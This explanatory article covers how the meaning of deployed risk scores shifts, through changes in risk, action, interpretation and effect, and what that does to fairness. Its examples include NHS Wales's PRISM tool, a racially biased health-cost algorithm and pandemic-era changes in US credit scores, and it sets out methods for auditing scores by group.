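# How the meaning of a model's scores changes after deployment, and what this does to fairness

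## What a score means and where that meaning can change

A risk score is a number or category that a statistical model gives a person, usually to estimate the chance that some recorded event will happen to them. Lenders score applicants on the chance of default, courts score defendants on the chance of a missed hearing or a new arrest, and health services score patients on the chance of a hospital stay. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60% of people in the United States live in a jurisdiction that uses risk assessment tools in pretrial release decisions.

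Developers usually check a score before launch by comparing its predictions with outcomes in old records. After launch, an institution acts on the score, and much can change even if the model's code does not. People with a given score may become more or less likely to experience the predicted event. Managers may attach a new action to the score, officials may come to trust or ignore it, and the action may start to have different effects. If these changes differ between groups, a score that passed a fairness test at launch can later contribute to unfair treatment.

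### From a score to its consequences

Ruth, an invented patient, is 71 and has diabetes and a weak heart. Each month her general practice runs a model over its records, and the model gives her a 30% chance of an emergency hospital admission within a year. That number is the score. The practice has a rule that anyone at 30% or above should get a home visit from a nurse. The 30% line is a threshold, the score at which the prescribed action changes, and "visit this patient" is the recommendation. Ruth's doctor has discretion, the freedom to follow the recommendation or set it aside, and the doctor's choice is the decision. The outcome is the recorded event that the model predicts, here an emergency admission during the year. The consequence is the decision's effect on Ruth. For example, a visiting nurse may catch an infection early, or may send her to a hospital she would otherwise have stayed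 out of.

Liu and colleagues write X for a person's recorded characteristics, D for the decision and Y for the outcome. The risk is R(X) = P(Y = 1 | X), and the simplest rule is to act when R(X) exceeds a threshold t. They criticize developers' standard practice of working with X and Y alone, as if no decision came between them.

The National Health Service (NHS) in Wales has a score much like Ruth's. PRISM, the Predictive Risk Stratification Model, uses 37 variables from routine health records and a deprivation index to give each patient of a general practice a percentage risk of emergency admission in the coming year. It sorts the practice's patients into four levels: the 0.5% with the highest scores, the next 4.5%, the next 15% and the remaining 80%. In *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018) tested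 the introduction of PRISM in 32 practices with about 230,000 patients.

### The four parts of a score's meaning

A score's meaning consists of the risk it stands for, the action attached to it, how decision-makers read it, and how that action affects the person scored.

The risk a model predicts depends on the care patients received when its data were collected. Suppose that half the patients with records like Ruth's had regular nurse visits in those years, and that chance alone decided who got them. Of the patients with visits, 20% had an emergency admission, compared with 40% of those without. A model with no information about the visits gives all these patients a risk of 30%. If the practice now sends a nurse to everyone with that score, the group's admission rate falls to 20%. If budget cuts end the visits, it rises to 40%. The untreated risk, meaning the chance of the outcome if nobody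 intervenes, was 40% throughout. Liu and colleagues find that developers more commonly predict the blended figure, which is the risk under past practice, than the untreated risk. They also note that other researchers use the term "zombie predictions" for scores that overestimate risk because the data behind them predate a reform.

The action that follows from a score can change even when the score stays the same. PRISM's levels depend on a patient's rank within the practice, so the cut-off scores vary from one practice to another. In the data of Snooks and colleagues, the second-highest level held patients with scores from about 7% to 60%, and the highest held patients from 19% to almost 100%, so a patient at 30% could fall in either. The trial's protocol, *Predictive risk stratification model*, set out individual case management for the top level and disease management across a population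 for the one below, and it let practices alter the size of each level. The difference in action is starker in courts. Liu and colleagues describe predictions of missed hearings that inform both detention and supervised release, and supervised release means electronic monitoring in Cook County but meant counselors and social services in a pilot in Queens, New York.

Reading concerns what officials think the score is for. Evans, Dale and colleagues (2021), in *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice*, interviewed doctors and managers at 18 of the PRISM practices. Most had used the tool mainly to satisfy a payment scheme that rewarded practices for listing and reviewing high-risk patients, and only two practices reported still using it after the paperwork was in. A few had added a pop-up to the records of high-risk patients, which one doctor treated as a sign to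 take those patients more seriously. The same score could therefore be a clinical warning or just an entry on a payment form, depending on the practice. Reading also covers whether officials follow a recommendation equally often for different groups, which was the issue with judges and bail in Kentucky.

The effect of the action taken in response to a score can also change. Policymakers hoped that tools like PRISM would keep people out of hospital, but Snooks and colleagues found a 1% rise in emergency admissions and an extra £76 in NHS costs per participant, without evidence of benefit. One doctor told Evans and colleagues about calling patients in to plan their care and then admitting them because they looked unwell. It is unclear how much of the rise came from the score, since practices took up the paid review work at the same time as the software. But the doctor's account shows how the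 effect could change even if the score and the rule stayed the same. A review may prevent an admission if a community nurse has time to treat the patient at home, but may lead to one if no nurse is free.

### Accurate predictions in an unfair system

In *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*, Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024) distinguish predictions from decisions, which much writing on fairness conflates. Events eventually show whether a prediction was accurate, but a decision has no correct answer to check it against, and people judge it by its purpose and its effects on people. Because decisions are what benefit or harm people, they argue that fairness is a property of the whole system, which includes both the prediction and the rule that turns it into action.

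Scantamburlo and colleagues use the example of a bank. Let p be the chance that an applicant repays, α the bank's profit on a repaid loan, β its loss on a default and γ what it could earn by using the money elsewhere. The expected value of lending is pα − (1 − p)β, which exceeds γ when p > (β + γ)/(α + β), so the bank should lend above that threshold. With a profit of 10, a loss of 40 and an alternative return of 2, the threshold is 42/50, or 84%. If a higher interest rate raises the profit to 20 and repayment chances stay the same, the threshold drops to 42/60, or 70%. An applicant with a 75% chance of repaying would now be approved instead of refused, even though the model has not changed. The researchers add that a rule that is fair at one threshold may not be fair at another.

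Showing this numerically requires definitions of fairness. Here S is the score, D = 1 means a visit, Y = 1 means an admission, and A is the person's group.

- Calibration within groups: in each group, the people given a score of 30% have the outcome about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other score. P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s.
- Equalized odds: the groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Among people who have the outcome, the same share of each group gets the action, and the same holds among people who do not have it. P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1.
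- Demographic parity: the same share of each group gets the action, whatever their outcomes. P(D = 1 | A = 0) = P(D = 1 | A = 1).

Calibration and equalized odds both need outcome data, which Ruth must wait a year to get. For some decisions, the data never arrive. A lender, for example, does not learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. Demographic parity needs only decisions and group membership, so an auditor can compute it in the first week, but it ignores differences in need. Scantamburlo and colleagues also define sufficiency, which requires that people who receive the same decision have the outcome equally often in each group. When the overall rate of the outcome differs between groups, no imperfect decision rule can satisfy both sufficiency and equalized odds.

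Now suppose a health board scores 2,000 patients for untreated risk. Half have long, detailed records, and the other half registered recently and have thin ones. In each group, 800 people score 10%. The other 200 with thin records all score 50%, because the model has too little information to tell them apart. Of the other 200 with detailed records, 100 score 30%, including Ruth, and 100 score 70%. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, and 180 people in each group would be admitted if nobody visited.

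| Threshold for a visit | Group | Visits | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Thin records | 200 | 100/180 = 56% | 100/820 = 12% |
| 30% | Full records | 200 | 100/180 = 56% | 100/820 = 12% |
| 60% | Thin records | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | Full records | 100 | 70/180 = 39% | 30/820 = 4% |

At a threshold of 30%, the system meets all three criteria. Then some nurses leave, and a manager raises the threshold to 60%. The scores are as well calibrated as before, but every patient with a thin record loses the visit, including 100 who are heading for an emergency admission.

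The model also seems partly to blame, since its poor information about new patients left them exposed. Scantamburlo and colleagues partly account for this. They hold the decision-maker responsible for fair decisions but require the modeler to provide calibration results and the spread of scores for each group. The spread would have shown the manager that no patient with a thin record scored above 50%. They leave aside the separate philosophical debate over whether merely believing something about a person can wrong them.

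A model can also harm people more directly while staying accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare dying cancer patients needless radiotherapy. It treats only those predicted to live longest by a model based on tumor growth, so patients with fast-growing tumors lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped. They die sooner, the gap in survival between patients with fast-growing and slow-growing tumors widens, and the model ranks patients by survival at least as well as before. The paper also considers a simple setting in which everyone previously got the same treatment and the model adds one yes-or-no characteristic. In that setting, a model that is well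 calibrated both before and after launch has changed nobody's chances, so it was useless for the decision. Steady accuracy after launch is therefore weak evidence that a system is good, and a fall in accuracy may mean that the treatment works.

### Changes in people, in risk and in use

Statisticians have names for some of these changes. Covariate shift is a change in p(x), the mix of characteristics among the people scored, while p(y | x), the chance of the outcome among people with the same recorded characteristics, stays the same. If a retirement complex opens near Ruth's practice, the patient list gets older, but a 71-year-old with her record is as likely to need a hospital as before. Concept shift, or concept drift, is a change in p(y | x). A new day clinic for heart patients might mean that people with Ruth's record need emergency beds less often. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment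 Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds label shift, in which the outcome becomes more or less common but the people who have it look the same as before, as with seasonal flu.

A score's meaning can change because of events outside the model or because of how the model is used. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give an aging population as an example of an outside cause. For a change caused by use, they describe a high readmission score that prompts follow-up care, which then prevents the readmission. This effect is called performative prediction, which Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) survey in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Changes in record-keeping are harder to classify. If doctors begin to order a blood test earlier, the recorded characteristics change even though the patients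 have not. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) treats such a change as both covariate shift and concept shift.

A change in use is a change in what people do with the score, such as a new threshold, a new action or a doctor who stops opening the list. It need not alter p(x) or the untreated risk. The manager who raised the threshold to 60% altered neither. But a change in use can sometimes look like concept shift. When cuts end the nurse visits, admissions among people scored at 30% rise to 40%, even though their untreated risk has not changed.

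Ordinary drift monitoring looks mainly for covariate and concept shift. Dolin and colleagues describe this monitoring as two statistical tests, one for whether the data have changed since launch and one for whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable margin. The second test needs outcomes, which often come late or never, and average performance can hide a decline in one group. Even this monitoring is rarely planned. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after launch.

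Publications on monitoring discuss changes in how people use a system separately from drift, and in less depth. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) names data drift and concept drift, then adds user behavior, workflow and changes to clinical guidelines as further factors. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) at NIST, the US standards agency, place drift detection under "functionality" in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They put people's interaction with systems in a separate category, which they call understudied. A participant in one of their workshops asked how to document "interpretive drift", meaning the way users change their behavior as they use a system. Their paper is mainly about generative AI, so it is only indirect evidence about risk scores, but the PRISM interviews describe much the same thing.

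### The order of an audit

An audit begins with a record of the score's intended meaning, because the auditor needs something to compare its current meaning with. The record covers which risk the score represents and under what treatment, which action follows at each threshold, how staff should interpret the score, and what the action should achieve.

The auditor next tests each part separately for each group. For the risk, the auditor compares outcomes among people with equal scores. For the action, the auditor examines rulebooks and software settings, and for the reading, the decisions that officials make at equal scores. For the effect, the auditor compares similar people with and without the action. The auditor then judges whether a measured change is real, since a small group or a batch of late records can produce a difference even when nothing has changed.

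Correction comes last because the remedy depends on which part changed. Recalibrating the model would help if people with Ruth's record had become healthier, but it would not help patients whose records contain little information and who lost their visits when the threshold went up.

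## Recording the intended meaning before launch

Suppose an auditor visits Ruth's practice two years after launch and finds that 20% of the patients who scored 30% had an emergency admission. If the developers meant 30% as the risk without nurse visits, the nurses may have prevented a third of the admissions, and the model needs no repair. If they meant it as the risk with the visits already in place, the model overestimates and needs recalibrating. The scores and admissions fit both readings equally well, so the auditor has to know which one the developers meant. By then, the developers may have left or remember it differently.

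A baseline written before launch avoids this problem. It also preserves evidence, because once nurses visit everyone above the threshold, nobody can observe how those patients fare without a visit. And it commits the institution to a purpose. If policymakers had never said that PRISM should reduce emergency admissions, a manager could have presented the rise in admissions as the discovery of unmet need.

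For the baseline, developers first define what the score predicts. They name the outcome, including the hospital codes that count as an emergency admission, and the time horizon, since a 30% risk within a month is more alarming than a 30% risk within a year. They describe the population, because a model built on data from pensioners may be inaccurate for students. They also state whether the score estimates the risk without treatment or the risk under current practice. If it is the risk under current practice, they describe that practice, for example that nurses were visiting half of the patients. Estimating the risk without treatment requires further assumptions or an experiment, so many developers can offer only the risk under current practice.

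The institution then records the permitted uses of the score, the action it will take at each threshold, and the benefit and harm it expects from that action. Finally, it adds a table of outcomes and decisions for each group at each score. Overall rates are not enough because two groups can have the same average risk but very different scores, as the patients with thin and full records did.

### Whether validity belongs to a test or to its use

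Educational testers have argued for decades about validity, their term for what makes a score trustworthy, and their arguments bear on what a baseline should contain. Most of them apply the term to how people interpret and use scores. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argued that a score's meaning must be valid, and so must any action that meaning implies. He thought validation could never be finished, because an interpretation that holds for one population or setting may fail in another. An interpretation can fail because the test leaves out part of what it should measure, or because it picks up something irrelevant. For example, a test of subject knowledge with needlessly hard reading passages gives low scores to students who know the subject but read poorly.

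Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, also holds that testers validate interpretations and uses, and he treats validation as an argument. The tester sets out the claims that lead from a score to a decision, then looks for evidence on each. The claims depend on how the score is used. *Validity*, a chapter of the 2014 testing standards from the American Psychological Association and two education bodies, gives the example of a mathematics test. A school that uses it to place students in a program assumes that they will benefit, while a college that uses it for admissions assumes that high scorers will cope with college work. The standards require developers to supply evidence for the uses they intend, and anyone who wants a different use must justify it themselves.

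*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a much simpler definition, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A thermometer would be valid because heat moves the mercury, whatever a doctor does with the reading. *The end of construct validity* (Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues, 2009) defends this view with the example of phlogiston, a substance that early chemists thought burning materials gave off. If validity were the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, measurements of phlogiston would have been valid until chemists refuted the theory. It seems more sensible to say that nobody ever measured phlogiston, since it didn't exist.

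This definition suits a score sold as a measure of "need" or "severity", because it requires the seller to explain how greater need produces a higher score. It suits a plain forecast less well. Ruth's 30% describes how often people with records like hers go to hospital, and the model need not be detecting any single quantity inside her.

The two camps also disagree about consequences. Messick includes them in validity, but more narrowly than his critics sometimes suggest. He counts bad consequences against validity when they come from a flaw in the measurement, such as the hard reading passages. When an accurate score leads to a bad result, he calls that a problem of social policy. Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, would remove consequences from validity almost entirely. He argues that what scores mean and whether to use them are separate questions,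 and that strong evidence on one cannot make up for weak evidence on the other. In an example he borrows, a man has a high reading on the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, and whether that reading indicates cancer does not depend on how well the treatment works. Cizek still wants institutions to study consequences, using the methods of program evaluation.

Cizek allows that consequences occasionally expose a fault in the measurement. In one experiment on packing golf balls, men did worse because they stood too close to the assembly line for their longer arms, so "packing speed" partly measured arm length. He considers such cases rare, but they may be common with risk scores, because acting on a score can change the outcome it predicts. Surgery doesn't make a PSA reading less accurate, but a 30% risk under current practice is no longer 30% once nurses start to visit. Cizek's separation works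 better for untreated risk, which the visits don't change.

Shepard (2016) defends a single definition covering both interpretation and use, and replies to Borsboom that simplicity does not guarantee good science. Borsboom (2017) also complains that validity theorists write about harmful consequences as if they were particles waiting to be discovered, and as if testing agencies could be expected to end up on the right side of history. This complaint is a reason to let patients help write the entry on expected harm.

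An auditor need not choose a side. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat the accounts of Borsboom and Kane as complementary, since one concerns what validity is and the other how to establish it. Each view suggests a different entry in Ruth's baseline:

| View | What the auditor would record |
|---|---|
| Messick | The groups and settings in which 30% should mean the same thing, and any harm that could come from a flaw in the score |
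| Kane | Every claim between the score and the visit, including the claim that a visit lowers the risk, with the evidence for each |
| Borsboom and colleagues | The attribute that the score is supposed to reflect, and how differences in it cause differences in the score |
| Cizek | Evidence on accuracy and evidence on the visits, with a separate verdict on each |

### How health cost came to be read as health need

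Many US hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital. The algorithm scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

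The algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but its developers trained it to predict total medical costs. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same scores. They had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anemia, and at the 97th percentile they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

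Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients. Because Black patients had lower costs at the same level of illness, they had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score.

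To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model could not be expected to match this, because the simulation used hindsight about who was ill. The researchers therefore trained three new models on the same kind of data, each to predict a different defensible outcome. The Black share of the highest-risk group nearly doubled across the three, from 14.1% for total costs to 21.0% for the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays and 26.7% for active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

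Doctors did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. The simulations left out administrative obstacles to enrollment, so these differences do not isolate the effect of the doctors' judgment. Even so, an institution that lists "a doctor reviews every case" as a safeguard should state how much correction it expects from that review.

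The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell to 7,758.

The meaning of this score had not drifted, since cost and need differed from the start. A baseline that listed the outcome as "total medical costs next year" and the use as "find the patients with the greatest health needs" would have made the mismatch easy to spot. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) recommend separating arguments about how to define a concept from arguments about how to measure it, so that people without technical training can join the first. Patients and nurses could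 have objected to cost as a definition of need without seeing any code. The program was also based on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from it, which Obermeyer and colleagues did not test.

### What each level of access allows

The researchers could explain the bias because they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and training target, along with data on the patients' later health. Most outside auditors have access to much less. The baseline should specify what an auditor can see, since an institution has more bargaining power with a vendor before it signs the contract.

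| Access | What an auditor can test | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | Which records raise or lower a score, and whether an update changes the scores of fixed test cases | Who gets scored, what staff do, and whether predictions come true |
| Scores and decisions | The spread of scores in each group, the share above each threshold, and decisions at equal scores | Whether the scores are accurate |
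| Outcomes as well | Calibration, true and false positive rates, and other outcomes at equal scores | What would have happened under a different decision |
| Permission to randomize | Untreated risk and the effect of the action in each group | Rare harms, and effects in places unlike the trial |

Using only the model, an auditor can detect changes that a calibration check would miss by scoring a fixed set of invented patient records again after every update. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) shows that equally accurate models can disagree systematically about the same cases. Suppose the old version of the hospital model gave 30% to half of the 200 high-risk patients with full records and 70% to the other half, and a new version gives them all 50%. Both versions are perfectly calibrated, but Ruth's score rises from 30% to 50% with no change in her health.

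An auditor who has the scores and decisions could notice within a week that a higher threshold had ended visits to patients with sparse records. Outcome data add much more, provided they include something other than the model's training target. An auditor who had only cost data would have approved the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which was trained to predict cost.

Randomization shows whether the people with the greatest needs gain the most, a question they had to leave open. It is easiest to defend when an institution cannot help everyone. If a practice has 200 eligible patients and enough nurses to visit 100, it can draw lots and compare admissions between the two groups. Admissions among the patients without visits then measure the untreated risk.

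### When group membership is missing

Patients' race needs to be recorded even if a model doesn't use it. The cost algorithm excluded race, and researchers could detect its racial bias only because the hospital had asked patients to identify their race. Without group data, an auditor who has every score and outcome can check whether the scores are accurate for patients overall, but not whether their accuracy differs by group.

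Partial data on ethnicity can mislead too. Suppose that, of the 200 patients with thin records who score 50%, 80 are recorded as ethnic group A, 80 as group B, and 40 have a blank entry. Half of each set had an emergency admission, so the score looks perfectly calibrated for both groups. But if the 20 blank-entry patients with an admission all belong to B and the other 20 all belong to A, the true rates are 60/100 in B and 40/100 in A. The reverse is equally possible, so the recorded figures are consistent with a gap of up to 20 percentage points in either direction. An auditor should report that range, then narrow it by asking a random sample of the 40 for their ethnicity.

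Simple rules for filling in blanks can hide the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues counted anyone who identified as Black as Black, separated those who named other races or ethnicities, and treated everyone left as White. Taken literally, this rule would count a patient with a blank entry as White. They acknowledge that their categories also kept them from studying people with more than one racial or ethnic identity.

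Some auditors instead guess a person's group from surname and address. The guesses can be useful for large populations, but their errors may distort the comparison. The method will misclassify many members of B who live in mostly A neighborhoods, and if those people are healthier than other members of B, it will make B look sicker than it is. It is better to ask people directly when they register, explain why, let them decline, and keep the answers away from the staff who make decisions. Blank entries should have their own row in every table, because newly registered patients are likely to have both thin medical records and missing ethnicity.

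### A baseline for the nurse visits

The health board with 2,000 patients could record its baseline on one page. If it tested the model on data from the year before nurses began home visits, the recorded admissions would reflect untreated risk.

| Entry | Health board's record |
|---|---|
| Outcome | First emergency admission to any hospital, from hospital records; planned admissions do not count |
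| Time horizon | 12 months from the date of the score |
| Population | Adults registered with the board's practices, including new patients |
| Type of risk | Untreated: the chance of admission without home visits, with all other care as it was in the test year |
| Permitted use | Offering home visits |
| Excluded uses | Refusing care, setting practice budgets, or ranking patients by general health need |
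| Action | At 30% or above, a nurse offers monthly visits; below 30%, usual care |
| Discretion | A doctor may add or remove a patient and must record the reason |
| Expected benefit | Visits prevent half of the admissions among visited patients, in both groups |
| Possible harm | Unnecessary admissions after a visit, and less nursing time for other patients |
| Changes to the threshold | The board approves them after counting who would lose visits in each group |
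| Group data | Length of record, known for everyone; self-reported ethnicity, blank for 20% of patients with thin records and 5% of those with full ones |
| Auditor's access | Scores, decisions and outcomes, plus 100 invented records to score after each update |

The second half of the page gives the figures for each group. The last column assumes that every eligible patient accepts the visits and that the visits work as well as the board hopes.

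| Group | Score | Patients | Admissions in the test year | Patients due visits | Admissions expected with visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin records | 10% | 800 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Thin records | 50% | 200 | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| Full records | 10% | 800 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Full records | 30% | 100 | 30 | 100 | 15 |
| Full records | 70% | 100 | 70 | 100 | 35 |

After a year, an auditor can compare actual admissions with the last column. If patients with thin records who scored 50% had about 50 admissions, the score and the visits are both working as planned, even though only 25% of those patients went to hospital. If they had 90, the auditor would first check whether the nurses had visited them. If they had, either the visits did little for these patients or the patients' untreated risk had risen, and the auditor could not tell which from the admissions figures alone.

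## Checking whether a score still stands for the same risk in each group

Once a baseline exists, an auditor can check whether people with a given score still have the outcome as often as they did before launch. The procedure repeats the developers' calibration test for each group and each period:

1. Fix the score bands in advance, and keep the same boundaries and the same version of the score in every period. Percentile bands such as PRISM's top 0.5% are unsuitable, because their boundaries move with the population.
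2. Record everyone's score at the start of a period, then wait until the full time horizon has passed.
3. Calculate the outcome rate for each combination of band, group and period.
4. Compare each rate with the baseline rate for the same band and group.
5. Where a rate has moved, find out whether the inputs, the population or the definition of the outcome changed.

An audit has to use scores recorded before the outcome, because the outcome can change later scores. A missed payment lowers a credit score, so an auditor who sorted borrowers by today's scores would find many of this year's defaulters in the lowest band simply because they had defaulted.

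Suppose a lender has 10,000 borrowers with a credit score of 680. At baseline, 5% of those with student loans and 5% of those without defaulted within a year. Two years later the lender repeats the check on another 10,000 borrowers with that score.

| Borrowers scoring 680 | Number | Defaults at baseline | Defaults now |
|---|---|---|---|
| With student loans | 3,000 | 150 (5%) | 240 (8%) |
| Without student loans | 7,000 | 350 (5%) | 350 (5%) |
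| All | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 590 (5.9%) |

A lender that investigates only changes of a full percentage point would ignore the rise in the pooled rate to 5.9%, although defaults among student-loan borrowers have risen by 60%. If it instead recalibrated everyone at this score to 5.9%, it would overstate the risk of 7,000 people whose behavior had not changed and still understate the risk of the other 3,000. If defaults among borrowers without student loans had fallen to 3.7%, the pooled rate would have stayed at about 5% and shown no sign of the change.

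A pooled rate can also raise a false alarm by rising when neither group has become riskier. If the rate stays at 8% for borrowers with student loans and 5% for those without, but the share with student loans grows from 30% to 60%, the pooled rate rises from 5.9% to 6.8%.

A group's own rate can change for reasons other than a change in people's finances. Credit bureaus, which keep records of people's debts and payments, may have started or stopped recording some kinds of late payment. Different people may now have the score. The lender's own decisions may have altered the outcome, as home visits do for Ruth. Or the definition of the outcome may have changed, as it did for some US mortgages. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures loans to many lower-scoring buyers, began to require late borrowers to complete a three-month trial plan before their loans counted as current again.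 FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit score, thinks this may partly explain a jump in recorded mortgage delinquency in January 2026 (FICO, 2026). An auditor who compared FHA borrowers with everyone else that month could have mistaken the effect of the new rule for an increase in FHA borrowers' risk.

FICO publishes part of the table an auditor needs, with results by score band and loan product but not by group of people. For car loans, it measured the share of accounts that fell at least 90 days behind in the 12 months after April 2025, sorted by the borrower's score that month. Compared with the year before, that share rose among borrowers scoring below 580 and stayed flat in every higher band. On credit cards, it fell in all bands. So in the same year, a low score came to mean more risk on a car loan and less on a credit card, although FICO uses a separate score for car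 loans.

### How pandemic relief moved US credit scores

US credit scores usually run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a safer borrower. Federal Reserve researchers call scores below 620 subprime, scores from 620 to 719 near prime, and scores of 720 or higher prime. McBride (2026), in *Q3 NY Fed Report*, notes that lenders have recently made almost no mortgages to people scoring below 620.

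From 2020, the US government paused payments on federal student loans, and many other lenders offered forbearance, which lets borrowers skip payments without a mark on their credit files. Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Credit Score Migration on Subprime Auto Loan and Credit Card Delinquencies*, found that the share of people with subprime scores fell from about 23% to 18% over the pandemic. Late payment then rose among those who remained. Borrowers with subprime scores were behind on 12% of what they owed on car loans in late 2019 and on 15% by the third quarter of 2023, the highest rate since 2000.

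To see how much of this came from people moving between categories, the researchers recalculated the 2023 figures using each borrower's score from the end of 2019. The percentages are shares of loan balances at least 30 days late.

| Loan and score category | Late in 2023, by up-to-date score | Late in 2023, by 2019 score |
|---|---|---|
| Car loans, subprime | 15.2% | 10.4% |
| Car loans, near prime | 2.6% | 2.5% |
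| Car loans, prime | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Credit cards, subprime | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Credit cards, near prime | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Credit cards, prime | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The overall rate was 3.5% for both kinds of loan, whichever scores the researchers used. The subprime rates differ because the people who left the category were safer than those who stayed. For example, if half of 100 subprime borrowers have a 5% chance of falling behind and half have a 15% chance, the average is 10%. If 25 of the safer ones move up to near prime, the average for the rest rises to almost 12%, even though nobody's risk has changed.

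Some of the gap would probably have appeared without a pandemic. A four-year-old score predicts less well than a recent one, so sorting people by old scores makes the low band look safer and the high band riskier. Prime cardholders do look riskier when grouped by their 2019 scores. Driscoll and colleagues warn that their calculation does not give a "true" subprime rate and leaves out people whose later missed payments would have pushed them into subprime. But the calculation does show that a lender could not use the rise from 12% to 15% to measure how much its customers' finances had worsened.

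The people who moved up may also have been riskier than their new scores indicated. Sánchez and Mori (2023), in *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency*, looked at working-age Americans who had scored below 600 three years earlier and above 600 one year earlier. Before the pandemic, the share of this group with a card payment at least 60 days late followed a pattern similar to the national rate. Among people whose scores improved during the pandemic, the gap over the national rate grew much wider and stayed wide. The gap also widened in the fifth of the country with the most card delinquency.

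They call this suggestive evidence that people who improved their scores during the pandemic were less financially stable than earlier improvers. The comparison group is all cardholders, including people who score 800. A more direct test would compare people who had recently reached 620 with people who had had that score for years.

### Hidden student-loan debts and their return

Pandemic relief raised some people's credit scores more than others'. According to Fortune's *Freezing student loan payments helped boost credit scores* (2022), low-income people with student loans had an average score of 575 in 2016, compared with 597 for low-income people without them. By the third quarter of 2021, the averages had risen to 623 and 622, respectively.

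The New York Fed's *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025) explains much of the rise. In 2020, the government marked late federal student loans as current. Among borrowers who had been behind in 2019 but had not defaulted, the median score rose from 501 to 575 within a year. A later program, Fresh Start, marked defaulted loans as current too, and the median score of people who had been in default in 2019 rose from 564 to 608. Payments resumed in October 2023, but for another year the government did not report missed ones to credit bureaus. By the end of that period, 9.7 million borrowers were behind on more than $250 billion of student debt, about 15.6% of the total, but lenders could see little of this in credit files.

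FICO's *Increased debt load poses risk to student loan borrowers* reports that during the pause on student-loan payments, these borrowers' scores rose more than other people's, yet they defaulted on some of their other loans more often than before the pandemic. FICO did not compare people with equal scores, but these findings suggest that a given score had come to understate student-loan borrowers' risk.

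Late student loans began to reappear in credit files in early 2025. The New York Fed's *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025) counted the borrowers who were current at the end of 2024 but at least 90 days behind three months later.

| Score at the end of 2024 | Newly delinquent borrowers | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 3.2 million | −74 |
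| 620 to 719 | 2.0 million | −140 |
| 720 or above | 0.4 million | −177 |

More than 2.2 million of them lost over 100 points, and more than a million lost at least 150. Those who already scored below 620 had little access to credit before the drop. The 2.4 million with higher scores faced refusals or higher interest rates, and the drop could also affect decisions by landlords and employers who check credit. An economist quoted in Kelley Blue Book's *End of Student Debt Relief Will Change Car Loans* estimates that dropping one credit tier adds almost three percentage points to the interest rate on a car loan, and dropping two adds more than six.

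By the third quarter of 2026, 10.9% of student-loan balances were at least 90 days late, but the rate at which balances newly became that late had fallen from 14.26% to 7.72% (Farrington, 2026, *New York Fed: Student Loan Delinquency Rises To 10.9%*).

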